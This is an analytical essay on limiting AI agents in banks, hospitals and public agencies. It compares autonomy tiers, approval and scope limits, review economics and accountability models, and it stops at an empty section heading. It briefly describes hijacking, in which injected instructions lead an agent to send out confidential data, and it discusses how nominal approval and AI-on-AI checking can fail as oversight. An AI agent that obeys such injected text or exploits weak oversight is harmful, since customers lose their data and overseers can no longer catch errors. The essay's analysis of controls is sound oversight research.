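# Limits on AI agents in regulated sectors: do they serve safety or keep the agents in use?

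## What it means to limit an agent, and the two reasons given for doing so

An AI agent is a system in which a language model chooses steps and uses software tools to carry out a task. It can change records or send instructions as well as produce text. Banks, insurers, hospitals, transport operators and public agencies now use agents. Most limit the agent to a narrow task and a fixed list of tools, and require a person to approve certain steps. At the Singaporean bank DBS, agents draft corporate credit assessments for about 1,500 employees. The payments company Stripe merges more than 1,300 agent-written code changes a week, after human review. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026) cites both figures from the companies' own announcements.

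People who defend such limits give two reasons. One is that limits prevent harm to customers, patients and the public. The other is that limits let an organisation keep its agent running, because supervisors, insurers or the organisation's own managers would otherwise shut it down. Both reasons often apply to the same limit, so few people separate them. But in some cases they justify different limits, and evidence for one is not necessarily evidence for the other.

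### Agents, chatbots and fixed workflows

A chatbot produces text, and a wrong answer does damage only if somebody acts on it. An agent calls tools that change something outside the conversation, such as by writing a file, updating a customer's record or committing code. The European Financial Services Round Table (EFR), an industry body, describes this in *Security Risks in Agentic AI for Finance* (2026) as a shift from "AI that answers" to "AI that acts".

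Ordinary automation also takes actions, but an agent chooses its own steps. Anthropic's *Building effective agents* distinguishes workflows, in which models and tools follow code paths set by a programmer, from agents, in which the model directs its own process and use of tools. A bank's program is a workflow if it always fetches a credit report, has a language model summarise it, and files the summary. It is an agent if the bank gives the model the same tools, tells it to complete the application, and lets it decide which tools to call, in what order, and when the job is done. An agent copes better with unforeseen cases, but it costs more, and an early mistake can compound through the later steps. Anthropic therefore advises developers to start with the simplest arrangement that works, and sometimes to build no agent at all.

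Limits make an agent more like a workflow. A *controllable automation module* is an agent that works on a defined task, with listed tools and stated stopping points, and whose actions people can check, halt and, where possible, undo. If the limits leave the model no choices to make, the agent becomes a workflow.

In a regulated sector, outside authorities have the power to stop what an organisation is doing. A bank or an insurer needs a licence to operate. The authority that grants the licence can withdraw it or order the firm to stop a particular activity, and named people inside the firm answer for what the firm does. The details differ between countries and between sectors such as hospitals and railways. A public agency usually holds no licence, but statute fixes its powers, and courts and auditors can call its officials to account. Using an AI agent does not change these arrangements.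 The Financial Stability Board's *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), a consultation report from the body that coordinates national financial authorities, makes a firm's board and senior management responsible for overseeing AI, and adds that following its non-binding advice does not release a firm from its duties under local law. A person may therefore have to answer for an action that an agent took and that she possibly never saw.

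### How much an agent does alone, and how much it can reach

An agent's *autonomy* is how much it does without a person taking part. Its *agency* is what it can see and change, for example by reading documents or making payments. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) draw this distinction in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, noting that earlier writers had used the words interchangeably. In their example, an agent that runs all day in the background with nobody watching, and whose only tool is a calculator, has high autonomy and low agency. An agent with many tools that keeps returning to its user for feedback has high agency and low autonomy. They also argue that developers choose the level of autonomy, and that it does not simply follow from how capable the model is. A very capable agent has little autonomy if it must consult its user before every action.

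Feng and colleagues tie agency to the capacity to form and carry out an intention. Safin and Balta (2026), writing about public-sector and other regulated uses in *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI*, leave intention out of their working definition and consider only what the system can perceive and affect. Their definition is more useful to an auditor, who can get most of that information from a list of permissions.

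An agent's agency and autonomy can each be limited. A *scope limit* lowers agency by restricting the tasks, data, tools or amounts that the agent can reach. An *approval limit* lowers autonomy by requiring a person to approve a given action before the agent takes it. The Financial Stability Board's draft of June 2026 included both boundaries on what agents can do and human approval for high-risk actions, such as transactions above a threshold, according to Khaleej Times' *Global watchdog calls for tighter controls on agentic AI in finance* (2026). In its final text of October, the Board added that firms should set clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must seek approval, according to CNA's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI*.

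An agent with no payment tool cannot make a payment, whether or not anyone is watching, but an approval limit works only if the approver checks what the agent proposes. Hsu and colleagues judge that, by type of action alone, a fully autonomous agent that can only read is a lower risk than an assistant that drafts a wire transfer for one-click approval. They add that sensitive data can raise the read-only agent's risk considerably. Their ranking also leaves out leaks and theft through security holes, so it doesn't show that an agent can safely have free access to medical records. Scope limits can also weaken because scope drifts. In its final text, quoted in PYMNTS's *FSB Says Banks Need to Have Company-Wide AI Regulation* (2026), the Board warns that agents' capabilities can change over time, especially if they gain new tools.

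Agency also comes in degrees, and the important differences concern how easily an agent's actions can be undone. Safin and Balta set out five levels. At the first, the model works only on text it is given. At the second, it also has safe local tools, such as a checker that flags missing fields in a form. At the third, it can search outside sources but cannot alter them. At the fourth, it can write to outside systems where mistakes are easy to undo, such as by creating a pending case note that a caseworker can amend. At the fifth, it can file the final submission, change the authoritative record or send money, and reversing these actions takes a formal cancellation or an appeal. For most purposes, the levels can be grouped into read-only, reversible and committed.

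Safin and Balta insist that whether an action can be reversed depends on the action itself, not on who authorised it. An approved payment, for example, is as hard to recall as an unapproved one.

Whether an action counts as reversible is partly a judgement. Hsu and colleagues sort actions into twelve classes, from reading and drafting, through internal notes and messages to customers, to payments and regulatory filings. The last classes cover changing access permissions and creating further agents, which expand what the system can do next. Hsu and colleagues rate messages to customers and third parties as hard to reverse. Safin and Balta give an example in which an email counts as reversible because the human recipient can catch a mistake. Both ratings are defensible, because that email goes to an office in the same organisation, where a colleague can forward a misdirected document, while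 a customer who has received the wrong notice has already read it.

### Five tiers, and one loan application

Engineers have graded automation for decades. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces the practice from a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank devised for controlling undersea vehicles remotely to the levels of driving automation that carmakers and regulators now use. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) collects several rival scales for AI agents. One reserves the word "agent" for its top level, full autonomy, yet adds in a footnote that most AI agents are not fully autonomous.

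The same level number can mean different things on different scales. Feng and colleagues name their five levels after the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. Their fourth level, at which the user signs off consequential actions, is closest to the third level of the scale that Hsu and colleagues propose. A supplier that advertises a "level four" agent may therefore mean one that stops for sign-off or one that never does.

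Hsu and colleagues define tiers T0 to T4 by what the agent does and by who or what takes over when the agent cannot continue.

| Tier | What the agent does | Who takes over when it cannot continue | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| T0 | Reads or suggests, and cannot act | The question does not arise: a person is doing the task | A research tool drafts a summary of an earnings call; the analyst publishes under their own name |
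| T1 | Helps with single actions, each at a person's explicit request | The person, who is in charge throughout | A tool drafts one client email; the relationship manager edits and sends it |
| T2 | Carries out a multi-step task inside strict bounds; a person approves every material action and sees which resource it will affect | The person, continuously | A loan-origination agent pauses before each system write |
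| T3 | Handles the whole task inside its bounds; requests help when uncertain or when a defined hazard trigger fires | The person, after a handoff at the system's request | A trade-surveillance agent closes low-scoring alerts and escalates any unknown pattern |
| T4 | Acts inside its bounds with no approval at the time; software blocks everything else | The system, which goes into a tested safe state as far as it can; a person learns of it afterwards | A model approves or declines card payments in real time |

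A sixth label, U for "unprofiled", covers any deployment for which nobody has specified the bounds or the fallback. Tiers apply to deployments rather than products, so two banks that buy the same software can end up two tiers apart.

For a loan application, the software at T0 reads the applicant's file and drafts a summary, and the loan officer does the rest. At T1, the officer asks for a credit report, reads it, then asks for an income check, and the software doesn't link these steps itself. At T2, where Hsu and colleagues place their example, the agent pulls the credit report, verifies income, location and credit history, and fills in the application by itself, but it pauses before each write to the bank's systems. The officer sees which record is about to change and approves, edits or rejects the change, so the officer is already involved in the case if the agent gets stuck.

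Hsu and colleagues don't extend the example to T3, but their definitions determine what would change there. The agent writes to the loan system itself and stops only when it is uncertain or when a trigger fires, such as a mismatch between the payslips and the tax record. The officer then takes over without having followed the case, so she has to work out what the agent has done, what it has changed, and why it stopped. Hsu and colleagues write that "the handoff is where the risk resides". The bank therefore has new things to measure: how long she takes to respond, how long she takes to gain competent control of the case, how much information reaches her, and what the agent does in the meantime.

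At T4, nobody approves the agent's actions as they happen. The bank sets the bounds in advance, perhaps one type of loan up to a certain amount for applicants in one country, and software blocks any write outside them. When the agent cannot go on, the system might leave the file pending, make no commitment to the applicant, and notify somebody. The design's ability to cap the damage matters much more than an officer's ability to step in quickly. Hsu and colleagues think a well-built T4 system can be safer than a T3 system whose human fallback is unreliable, so the scale does not rank systems by danger.

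They also assign the tier based on evidence of how approval works in practice. If the approval log shows officers accepting every proposed write by reflex, without edits, the deployment counts as T3 even if it is still set to T2. *Nominal approval* is sign-off without real examination of the action. Feng and colleagues list "meaningless rubber stamping" among the unsolved problems of the approver role, and observe that an agent that needs only a simple approval to go ahead carries much the same risk as one that needs none.

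Card-fraud screening sits at the top of the scale but is still tightly controlled. The model approves or declines a payment within milliseconds, so no person could approve each decision. Yet the system fits the description of a controllable automation module, because it has one task and can act only within rules the bank has set. Staff can review its decisions afterwards and unblock a card, but the sale is still lost (Hsu and colleagues rate the blocking of a card as partially reversible). An agent can therefore be limited by a narrow scope instead of by a person's approval of each decision. The Board's June draft moved in the same direction, according to The Asian Banker's *Financial Stability Board points banks towards AI monitoring AI*, which describes its advice on oversight as shaped by the limits of what human review can achieve at scale.

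The fraud-detection system in this example may not be an AI agent under the definition at the start of this section. The Financial Stability Board lists fraud detection among banks' uses of traditional AI, and a model that scores payments need not contain a language model or choose any steps. The example shows that high autonomy and tight control are compatible, but it doesn't show whether a language-model agent with the same freedom would be as predictable.

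### The means of limiting

Safin and Balta describe six design tactics, three that act on autonomy and three that act on agency. Five can limit an agent, and the sixth reduces human control over it.

A *checkpoint* is a pause at a fixed step, where a person can approve, reject or correct the agent's output. It happens every time, however good the output looks, and an auditor can find it because the step is fixed. *Escalation* is a pause that the agent initiates when its confidence falls below a threshold, when the inputs contradict each other, or when the case lies outside its permitted scope. Escalation means people don't have to review the easy cases, but it depends on the system detecting its own uncertainty, so a mistake made with high confidence goes unreviewed. Feng and colleagues raise a related worry, that an agent told to seek approval for consequential actions may not reliably identify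 them.

The simplest agency tactic is to withhold a tool. If the task needs only part of what a tool can do, designers can *fence* the tool by restricting the targets it can address or the values it accepts. A fenced write tool in the loan system might accept income and address data and reject anything that touches the credit decision. Because the check is in the tool's own code, it blocks any forbidden call the model makes, which a prompt instruction cannot guarantee. In *write staging*, the agent writes a provisional entry to a draft layer, and the entry does not change the authoritative record until a separate step promotes it. Until then, the action can be reversed. Some older systems have no draft state, so the organisation has to build a staging layer and accept the delay.

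The sixth tactic, delegation to a sub-agent, has another agent do a part of the work that a person used to do. This increases autonomy and makes errors harder to attribute.

All of this assumes that someone has defined where the agent is supposed to work. Hsu and colleagues call this the *operational design domain*, a term from car certification for the stated conditions under which a system is meant to work and outside which it must stop or hand over control. The conditions include the use, the data, the customers, the jurisdiction and the consequences of failure. In one of their examples, a market-research agent should refuse an instruction about margin calls.

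Safin and Balta think that the two kinds of tactics can substitute for each other. An agent that scans new legislation and posts briefings on an internal dashboard can run almost unattended because it can only read, but one that can update official records needs a person to trigger each step. They sketch this trade-off as a set of curves but say they assume no formal relationship.

The substitution happens in their first worked example, where the designers left out an approval limit because expected errors had fallen. A public-sector organisation wanted incoming letters, emails and receipts classified, summarised and forwarded to the right office. The designers restricted the agent's access to the document system, gave it an email tool, and considered having an expert review each item before it went out. As the classifier improved, the expected number of misdirected items fell below the level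 at which reviewing every item seemed warranted, so the production system sends only low-confidence items to an expert. Safin and Balta give neither the error rate nor the threshold, so a reader cannot judge whether dropping full review was a good decision.

In the second example, an agent translates the eligibility criteria of public funding programmes into executable rules and writes them to a database without a human approving each rule. Applicants check their own project profile before the search runs, and the system marks a programme as unconfirmed where eligibility is unclear. The paper places this rule-writing at its reversible level, but elsewhere mentions the risk of "irreversible rule generation". Both descriptions may be right. Staff can correct a rule in a minute, but an applicant whom a faulty rule has excluded may never hear of the programme and so has no reason to complain.

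### Two reasons for the same limit

The *harm-reduction claim* is that limits are justified mainly because they prevent or reduce harm to customers, patients or the public. The *continuity claim* is that limits are justified mainly because they keep an agent authorised, affordable, trusted and in use. Someone who holds either claim can welcome the other benefit as a side effect, so the disagreement is about which benefit is the main justification.

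Safety and continued use are connected, because a harmful failure can end an agent's deployment and other people's deployments too. Hsu and colleagues, whose larger argument is that common evidence about agents' limits would speed adoption, expect that a serious incident at a regulated firm would bring a coarse regulatory response that held back beneficial uses. On that view, preventing harm helps keep agents in use. Switching off a useful agent can also leave customers worse protected, since the Financial Stability Board notes that a financial firm without AI may be less able to monitor and manage fraud. In its summary, the Board gives both reasons, saying that good risk management will promote "sustained value creation" by firms and help minimise risks to financial stability. It does not say what a firm should do if the two conflict.

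A limit can satisfy one of these claims but not the other in two ways, and the loan agent at T2 illustrates both. Suppose, with invented figures, that the agent writes to the bank's systems eight times per application, and that an officer needs three minutes to check each write properly, or twenty-four minutes in all. If the same officer could process the whole file by hand in thirty minutes, the agent saves six, and that saving has to cover the model, the logging and the testing. The checks catch mistakes, and applicants fare better than they would with an unsupervised agent, but the checks also make the agent too costly to run, so the bank turns it off. Under the harm-reduction claim, the limit was a success while it lasted, but under the continuity claim it was a failure. Safin and Balta have this case in mind when they warn that an agent under too tight a constraint offers negligible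 practical benefit.

Suppose the officers spend three seconds on each write. Approval then takes twenty-four seconds per file, and the agent still saves nearly the whole half hour. The log shows that a named officer agreed to every change, so a supervisor can find out who is responsible. But wrong incomes enter the system as often as they would with no approval step. This limit keeps the agent in use without reducing harm, so only the continuity claim can justify it. An advocate of harm reduction should want it repaired or removed, and might add that it also does some harm, because anyone who reads the log will believe that somebody checked the changes.

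Telling which case a real deployment resembles requires knowing how often errors get through with and without the limit, and whether the agent stayed in use. The number of approvals on file shows neither, since officers in both banks approve eight writes per application. How long officers spent on each write, and how often they edited or refused one, would at least distinguish the careful bank from the careless one.

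## The theoretical arguments for and against limits

Most arguments for limiting agents are based on a few assumptions about errors, reviewers or institutions rather than data from any particular bank or hospital. Several of those assumptions fail in ordinary cases. When one fails, the argument may still support some kinds of limit but not others.

### Errors that multiply

Suppose an agent gets each step of a task right 99% of the time, and the task succeeds only if every step is right. If errors are independent, the agent succeeds at a 10-step task about 90% of the time (0.99^10) and at a 100-step task about 37% of the time (0.99^100). *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) also warns, without numbers, that cascading errors compound the risk of a wrong outcome in multi-step agents. The natural remedies are short tasks and fixed checkpoints.

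On the same figures, frequent checkpoints can reduce the work an agent has to repeat. If an officer checks the work only after all 100 steps, and the agent starts again whenever she finds a mistake, it will run about 273 steps on average before it delivers a clean file. If she checks every ten steps and the agent repeats only the faulty ten, it will run about 111. Both averages assume that she catches every mistake. If she catches only 60% of the faulty blocks, about 66% of files end up clean, compared with 37% without checks, and she will have signed off the remaining third with errors in them.

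The formula leaves out an agent's ability to correct its own mistakes. If the agent fixes nine in ten of them before moving on, its effective error rate per step falls to 0.1%, and the 100-step task succeeds about 90% of the time. Agents often get feedback that lets them do this, as when code fails to compile or a database rejects a malformed entry. But a wrong income in the right format triggers no error message. Self-correction therefore works worst on plausible errors, which are the ones likely to harm a loan applicant.

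Errors may also be correlated. If an agent misunderstands one application in a hundred, it may get every step of that application wrong and every other step right. It is then 99% reliable per step, but it also completes 99% of its 100-step tasks, so the formula is too pessimistic for a single task. The danger is that the same error can repeat across many tasks. If the agent misreads a rule about self-employed income, every self-employed applicant gets the wrong result, and a second copy of the same model will probably misread it too. Hsu and colleagues describe the equivalent fault on platforms where staff build their own agents: a compromised entry in the tool catalogue would affect every agent at once, and no single agent's record would show it.

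So the 37% figure is a poor forecast for any real agent. An organisation does better to measure how often whole tasks succeed. It still makes sense to limit how many steps an agent can take before a person or a software rule checks its work, provided that the check doesn't miss the same errors the agent does.

### Fewer corrections, smaller powers

Safin and Balta treat autonomy and agency as a trade-off because people who take less part in the work have fewer chances to correct mistakes. The agent is then reliable only if its tools and data stay within what the model can handle alone. Safin and Balta consider an agent with broad powers and little supervision the hardest to deploy, such as one that files contracts and writes to authoritative records at every step while a person merely watches.

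They assume no formal relationship between the two dimensions, so a formal version needs an extra assumption. Suppose an agent errs with probability p, people catch a share h of its errors, and each uncaught error does damage D. The expected damage per action is then p(1 − h)D. If an organisation tolerates a fixed amount of expected damage, the D it can allow for a given p is proportional to 1/(1 − h). If reviewers catch 90% of errors, the organisation can allow ten times the potential damage it could allow without reviewers. If they catch 60%, it can allow two and a half times as much, and if they approve actions without checking them, it can allow no increase.

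In this version, the coupling depends on how many errors people correct, not on whether an approval step exists. A bank that adds a sign-off and then gives the agent a payment tool may have increased its risk. The formula also treats a thousand $10 errors as equivalent to one $10,000 error, which a supervisor or a patient might reasonably reject. An organisation that worries about rare, irreversible losses needs a hard cap on D as well as a tolerable average loss.

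### Does risk rise with autonomy?

Mitchell and colleagues argue that nobody should develop fully autonomous agents, which they define as agents that can write and execute their own code beyond predefined constraints, because such agents could override human control. Their broader premise is that risks to people increase as users give up more control. To support it, they collected statements about agents from research papers, product descriptions, industry surveys and news articles. They sorted these by the value at stake, such as accuracy or safety, and judged how the risks and benefits change across five levels of autonomy. The levels range from programs in which the model's output has no effect on what happens next to programs that the model writes itself.

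One of their examples is hijacking, in which an outsider gets instructions to an agent and makes it send out confidential data. The outsider can then use the data to damage the user's reputation or finances and to find further targets. An agent with access to files and email can send the data, while a summarising tool with no outside connection cannot. In this case, giving the agent more control clearly makes more harm possible.

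But the example concerns agency at least as much as autonomy. The five levels measure how much of the program the model controls, and an agent that can write arbitrary code can access nearly everything its computer can. A card-fraud system at tier T4 approves payments with nobody monitoring it, but it cannot write code, so the proposed prohibition doesn't apply to it. The argument therefore supports scope limits better than approval limits.

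The broader premise is also too strong. Safin and Balta restate it as the claim that every increase in autonomy increases risk, which a single counterexample would disprove. Hsu and colleagues offer a possible one, a T4 system with a tested safe state that is less dangerous than a T3 system with an unreliable human fallback. Mitchell and colleagues themselves call some values "countervailing", meaning that autonomy brings both risks and opportunities. One is assistance, as when an agent helps a blind user navigate busy staircases. Even if autonomy increases risk, choosing the best level requires knowing what benefit a limit would remove. Mitchell and colleagues judge that semi-autonomous systems offer the better balance, but their sources mostly describe possible harms and benefits, which does not establish how often each occurs.

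*AI Must not be Fully Autonomous* (2025) agrees with them. It also discusses Riesen's 2022 moral case for fully autonomous weapons that reliably follow the laws of war, and objects that Riesen never explained how anyone would validate that reliability. A bank's loan agent raises the same question of how to validate reliability, even if risk does not rise with autonomy.

### Claims that outsiders can test

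A bank's customers, counterparties and examiners usually cannot watch its agents work, so they rely on the bank's own description. Hsu and colleagues argue that such descriptions have no shared form, and that trust and adoption therefore lag behind what agents can do. Their remedy is the *bounded claim*, a claim that an agent works reliably at a stated tier, in a stated domain, for stated actions and under stated controls. People can test a claim like this, but not the general claim that an agent is reliable, because no set of tests covers everything an unrestricted agent might do.

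One proposal defines an agent's scope in a deployment D as S(D) = (T, O, A⁺, A⁻, C), where T is the autonomy tier, O the operational design domain, A⁺ the permitted actions, A⁻ the prohibited actions and C the controls around the agent. Evidence can refute each part separately. The claim about the tier fails if the approval log shows reflexive acceptance, and the claim about the domain fails if the agent carries on after leaving it. The claim about actions fails if the agent's credentials allow an action that isn't on the permitted list, and the claim about controls fails if a documented control is missing from the running system.

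One worked example is an agent that sorts alerts about suspicious retail transactions. It may read case data, look up guidance, draft a narrative and recommend an outcome. It is not allowed to close the case, freeze an account, contact the customer or file a report with the authorities. A fabricated fact in a narrative blocks the claim, however good the average draft is. The claim lasts for one month, or until the bank makes a material change to the model, the tools, the types of crime covered or the controls. An *invalidation list* names the changes that void a claim or force a retest, including a new domain, a more consequential action, the removal of a critical control, and a model update that can alter tested behaviour.

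The evidence has three grades, depending on whether a bank compiles the claim from its own documents, tests it in its own environment, or has an independent assessor run the tests. The overall grade is the lowest grade among the four parts (the two lists of actions count as one). Excellent evidence about software controls therefore can't raise the overall grade if nobody has tested the approvals.

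The reasoning is sound within its scope and favours limits, because each extra power requires more tests. But a bank can truthfully make a bounded claim about a harmful agent, because Hsu and colleagues leave the choice of limits to the institution and its regulators and exclude fairness, explainability, consumer compliance and cybersecurity from the claim. An agent that stays within its bounds could have a valid profile even if it treats one group of applicants worse than another.

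The invalidation rules are designed to make agents trustworthy enough to keep, but they can also take many agents out of use. In another example, a supplier ships a new version of the model behind a payments agent, and the agent's profile is suspended until somebody retests it. If the supplier updates its model every month, the bank must retest every month or stay on an old version. A breach can affect more agents on a platform, because a breach of the platform's own claim voids the profile of every agent built on it. BNY reports that 20,000 employees are building agents on its platform, so one such breach there could void the profiles of a very large number of agents on the same day.

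The other half of the assurance argument is a forecast by Hsu and colleagues that a serious incident would bring a coarse regulatory response if it came before a shared framework existed. Michael Hsu was Acting Comptroller of the Currency, the head of the US agency that supervises national banks, so the forecast is informed, but he and his co-authors give no precedent for it. If they are right, a firm's reason to prevent errors goes well beyond the money each error loses.

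### When a review pays

A simple rule shows how much that extra reason can matter. The rule is an illustration with invented numbers and comes from no published source. Reviewing an action pays when

c · p · (L + qV) > r

Here c is the share of errors the reviewer catches, p is the chance that the action is wrong, and L is the direct loss from an error. q is the chance that an error ends the deployment, V is the value of the deployment, and r is the cost of one review.

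If c is 60%, p is 1%, L is $50 and r is $2, a review prevents an average of 30 cents of direct loss, which does not justify its $2 cost. If one error in 10,000 also leads somebody to shut down the agent, and the deployment is worth $10 million, each error carries a further expected cost of $1,000. The review is then worth $6.30, and about 95% of that value comes from keeping the agent in use.

The table varies the loss, the chance of shutdown and the value of the deployment, and keeps c, p and r as they were.

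| Situation | L | qV | Value of one review | Worth $2? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only direct harm counts | $50 | $0 | $0.30 | No |
| One error in 10,000 ends a $10 million deployment | $50 | $1,000 | $6.30 | Yes |
| One error in 10,000 ends a $100,000 deployment | $50 | $10 | $0.36 | No |
| Embarrassing error, nearly harmless: one in 1,000 ends a $10 million deployment | $5 | $10,000 | $60.03 | Yes |
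| Harmful error that nobody traces to the agent | $300 | $0 | $1.80 | No |

A firm guided by continuity will limit the failures that people would notice, which may not be the most harmful ones. In the table, the firm pays to review letters that might embarrass it but do only $5 of harm each, while it leaves unchecked the wrongful rejections that cost applicants $300 each. One of those rejected is the applicant whom a faulty rule excludes from a funding programme she never hears about. The firm also does less to protect customers from an unprofitable agent's mistakes than from a profitable one's, although the same mistake hurts them equally.

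The rule can favour nominal approval. Suppose a three-second sign-off catches no errors but cuts q by three quarters, because the bank can show that a named officer agreed to every change. With a $10 million deployment, the sign-off saves the bank $7.50 per action. Adding a proper examination would then be worth only $1.80, which is less than it costs, so a bank that cares only about continuity would use the sign-off alone.

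Supervisors can change this calculation. If a bank must compensate customers, L includes losses that the bank could otherwise ignore. If it must look for hidden errors and report them, q rises for exactly the failures that a bank concerned only with continuity would neglect. With both duties in place, the harm-reduction claim and the continuity claim support the same limits in more cases.

The rule treats q as constant, but a hundred identical errors in one day are much more likely to end a deployment than a hundred scattered over a year. A firm that has never had an agent shut down also cannot estimate q with any confidence. Firms' reports of review costs and experiments on catch rates can at least narrow down r and c.

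### The price of checking

The review rule takes the cost of a review as given. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, model how that cost might change as agents improve. They treat the economy as a range of tasks, each with a cost of automating it and a cost of verifying the result. The cost of automating falls as computing power and recorded knowledge grow. The cost of verifying is w·t/S, where w is the expert's wage, t is the time until the true outcome is known, and S is the expert's accumulated experience. That time can be milliseconds for an error caught by a compiler or years for an investment.

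In Catalini and colleagues' model, firms automate a task when doing so costs less than the human wage, and they can afford to verify it when verification costs less than a given budget. The dangerous tasks are those that are cheap to automate but too expensive to verify. A firm that deploys agents on these tasks keeps the gains while other people bear part of the risk, so deploying them without verification can be rational for the firm. Catalini and colleagues prove that as computing power grows, the share of tasks that agents can do cheaply approaches 100%, while human experience still limits the share that people can verify.

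Agents may also reduce people's experience. In the simplified version of the model, experience settles at the time people spend on routine work and practice, divided by the rate at which skill fades. If agents take over half of the routine work and nobody adds training, experience halves, and at a given wage the cost of verification doubles. A loan officer who has never processed payslips would have trouble noticing an odd one. Using AI to check AI lowers the measured cost of verification, but Catalini and colleagues expect that shared blind spots will make the figures look better while the agents drift further from what people intended.

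They derive from this a cap on the amount of agent labour, X/((1 − τ)(1 − s)), where X is the volume of misaligned, unverified work that society or a firm will tolerate, τ measures how well the agents follow human intent, and s is the verified share of their output. If the unverified share falls from 20% to 10%, the cap doubles. Here verification both reduces harm and allows more agents, so both justifications for limits support it.

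The central result depends heavily on the assumption that computing power lowers the cost of work but not the cost of checking it. Catalini and colleagues accept that better monitoring could shorten t, so whether the gap widens in a particular bank has to be measured. They also take wages, the verification budget and the growth of computing power as given in the simplified model.

The model applies only partly to a real bank. It penalizes the whole wait until the outcome is known, on the grounds that an undetected error remains a liability throughout. A mortgage may take years to default, but an officer can compare the stated income with a tax record in three minutes and catch some of the errors a loan agent is likely to make. The model better fits hospital decisions that only the result can show to be right or wrong, such as an unusual choice of treatment.

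A licensed firm cannot always choose its own verification budget, since the law may require a check whatever it costs. Catalini and colleagues allow for this by noting that liability, insurance and enforcement can change the budget, B. A bank that cannot afford proper verification, and is not allowed to deploy an agent without it, can leave the task to people or approve the agent's work without properly checking it. The model treats output as either verified or unverified, so it does not describe a bank that records verification without doing any.

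### Who answers for the outcome

Regulated sectors also need somebody to answer for a bad result. Tibebu and Shemtaga (2026), in *The Accountability Horizon*, present a theorem that, above a certain level of autonomy, no assignment of responsibility can satisfy four conditions:

- Only participants who causally contributed to an outcome bear responsibility for it.
- Nobody's share exceeds their ability to foresee the outcome.
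- At least one participant has more than a trivial share.
- The shares add up to 100%.

The theorem covers groups in which people and AI agents influence one another in a loop. In Tibebu and Shemtaga's hospital example, a diagnostic model informs a treatment model, a physician reviews the recommendation, and the physician's updates go back to the diagnostic model. An agent's *compound autonomy* is the product of two fractions: how often it acts outside what its supervisor would approve, and how far its beliefs are independent of the supervisor's. Tibebu and Shemtaga assume that each agent's behaviour is a mixture of a human-aligned part and an autonomous part, that foresight goes together with causal influence, and that the feedback in the loop settles down.

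Let Λ be the lowest compound autonomy among the agents in a loop with N members. Some outcomes depend only on what happens inside the loop, so only its members can bear responsibility for them. In the proof, each member's foresight is at most 1 − Λ because their prediction depends on at least one partly autonomous agent. Together, the members can therefore bear at most N(1 − Λ) of the responsibility. When Λ exceeds 1 − 1/N, which is two-thirds for a loop of three, this total is below 1 and some responsibility belongs to nobody.

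Both of Tibebu and Shemtaga's main worked examples fall below the threshold. The hospital has a Λ of 0.175, so its three members could bear up to 2.475 in total, more than the 1 required. A trading firm with eight agents has a Λ of 0.621 and a total of 1.137. If its Λ rose to 0.70, there would be no one to bear 10% of the responsibility. They specified these values themselves. They also ran the calculation on 3,000 randomly generated systems, which they say tests the model's consistency and not its fit to real deployments. If people review an agent's output and nothing flows back to the agent during the same decision, there is no loop and the theorem does not apply, however autonomous the agent is.

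A loan agent at tier T2 forms a loop of two with the officer if it revises its proposals after the officer rejects them. If the officer would approve nine in ten of the agent's proposed actions, the agent's compound autonomy is at most 0.1, below the two-member threshold of one-half. So even taken at face value, the theorem poses no problem for an agent under such close control.

The condition about foresight makes the result hard to accept as stated. Tibebu and Shemtaga measure foresight by the probability of the outcome, given what the participant did and knew. Suppose three doctors, with no software involved, jointly choose a treatment that kills one patient in fifty. Each doctor could foresee a death with 2% probability, so each can bear at most 2% of the responsibility, and 94% belongs to nobody. By this standard, no small team is ever fully accountable for an unlikely accident. Courts,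 however, can find people negligent for unlikely harms they should have guarded against. The proof that an acceptable assignment exists below the threshold also requires the members' foresight to add up to at least 1, a condition taken from a legal theory of causation and not derived from the model.

The model also allows software to bear responsibility. In the hospital loop, the physician can bear at most 82.5%, so at least 17.5% must fall on the two models, which the hospital cannot discipline or sue for damages. Real institutions name a person who answers for the outcome regardless of what she caused or foresaw. Tibebu and Shemtaga list this among the ways to avoid the impossibility, though it breaks their first two conditions. Financial regulators do something close to this when they hold boards responsible. Courts can also hold several defendants jointly liable for a harm that nobody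 can divide. Tibebu and Shemtaga add that the impossibility disappears if only the group needs to have caused the outcome, as in some relational traditions of ethics.

The theorem therefore does not show that nobody would be accountable in a hospital with very autonomous agents. It does draw attention to the named person, who may have to answer for results she had no practical way to predict. Even without the proof, a bank could usefully adopt one of the paper's design suggestions, which is to prevent an agent from adapting to its reviewer while a decision is still open.

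### Limits that outlast their reasons

As models improve, a limit set for an unreliable model may stop making sense. Safin and Balta argue that a task that needs human approval under a weaker model may run safely without it under a stronger one, once errors become too rare for human correction to be necessary. This is why the public-sector agent that sorts incoming letters no longer undergoes full review.

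The review rule gives the same result. With a $10 million deployment and the other figures unchanged, reviews cost more than they are worth when the error rate is below about 0.32%. At 0.1%, a $2 review is worth 63 cents, so the bank loses about $1.4 million on reviews over a million actions.

This is a good argument against approval limits, which add work to every action. It is much weaker against scope limits. Withholding a payment tool from an agent that sorts letters adds no work per letter. It also protects the organisation if an attacker hijacks the agent, and an error rate measured on ordinary letters does not predict what a hijacked agent will do.

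An organisation may also respond to a better model by giving it more important work. If the error rate falls to 0.1% but the deployment grows to $100 million, a review is worth $6.03, almost what it was worth before. And people may have to stay involved to remain useful. Catalini and colleagues cite a 2020 paper by Athey and colleagues, who found that workers have less incentive to gather information when AI has formal authority to decide. A firm can therefore do better by leaving some decisions to people even when the AI predicts more accurately.

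The bank also has to show that the error rate has fallen. To be 95% confident that the rate is below 0.32%, it needs about 940 independent actions in a row without an error. Under the invalidation rules of Hsu and colleagues, a model update that can alter tested behaviour voids the old evidence, so the count starts again and the bank will often have the least evidence about its newest and best model.

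Much of the disagreement is about what should happen when nobody has renewed the evidence. Under a one-month validity period, the assurance behind the agent's permissions lapses unless somebody tests the agent again. People who worry about outdated limits would rather have the limit lapse unless somebody can still justify it. In either case, the bank needs an up-to-date error rate, and abolishing review would remove an important way of measuring it. Reviewing a random one in twenty actions would keep the error rate up to date at an average cost of ten cents per action.

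## What regulators require and the reasons they give

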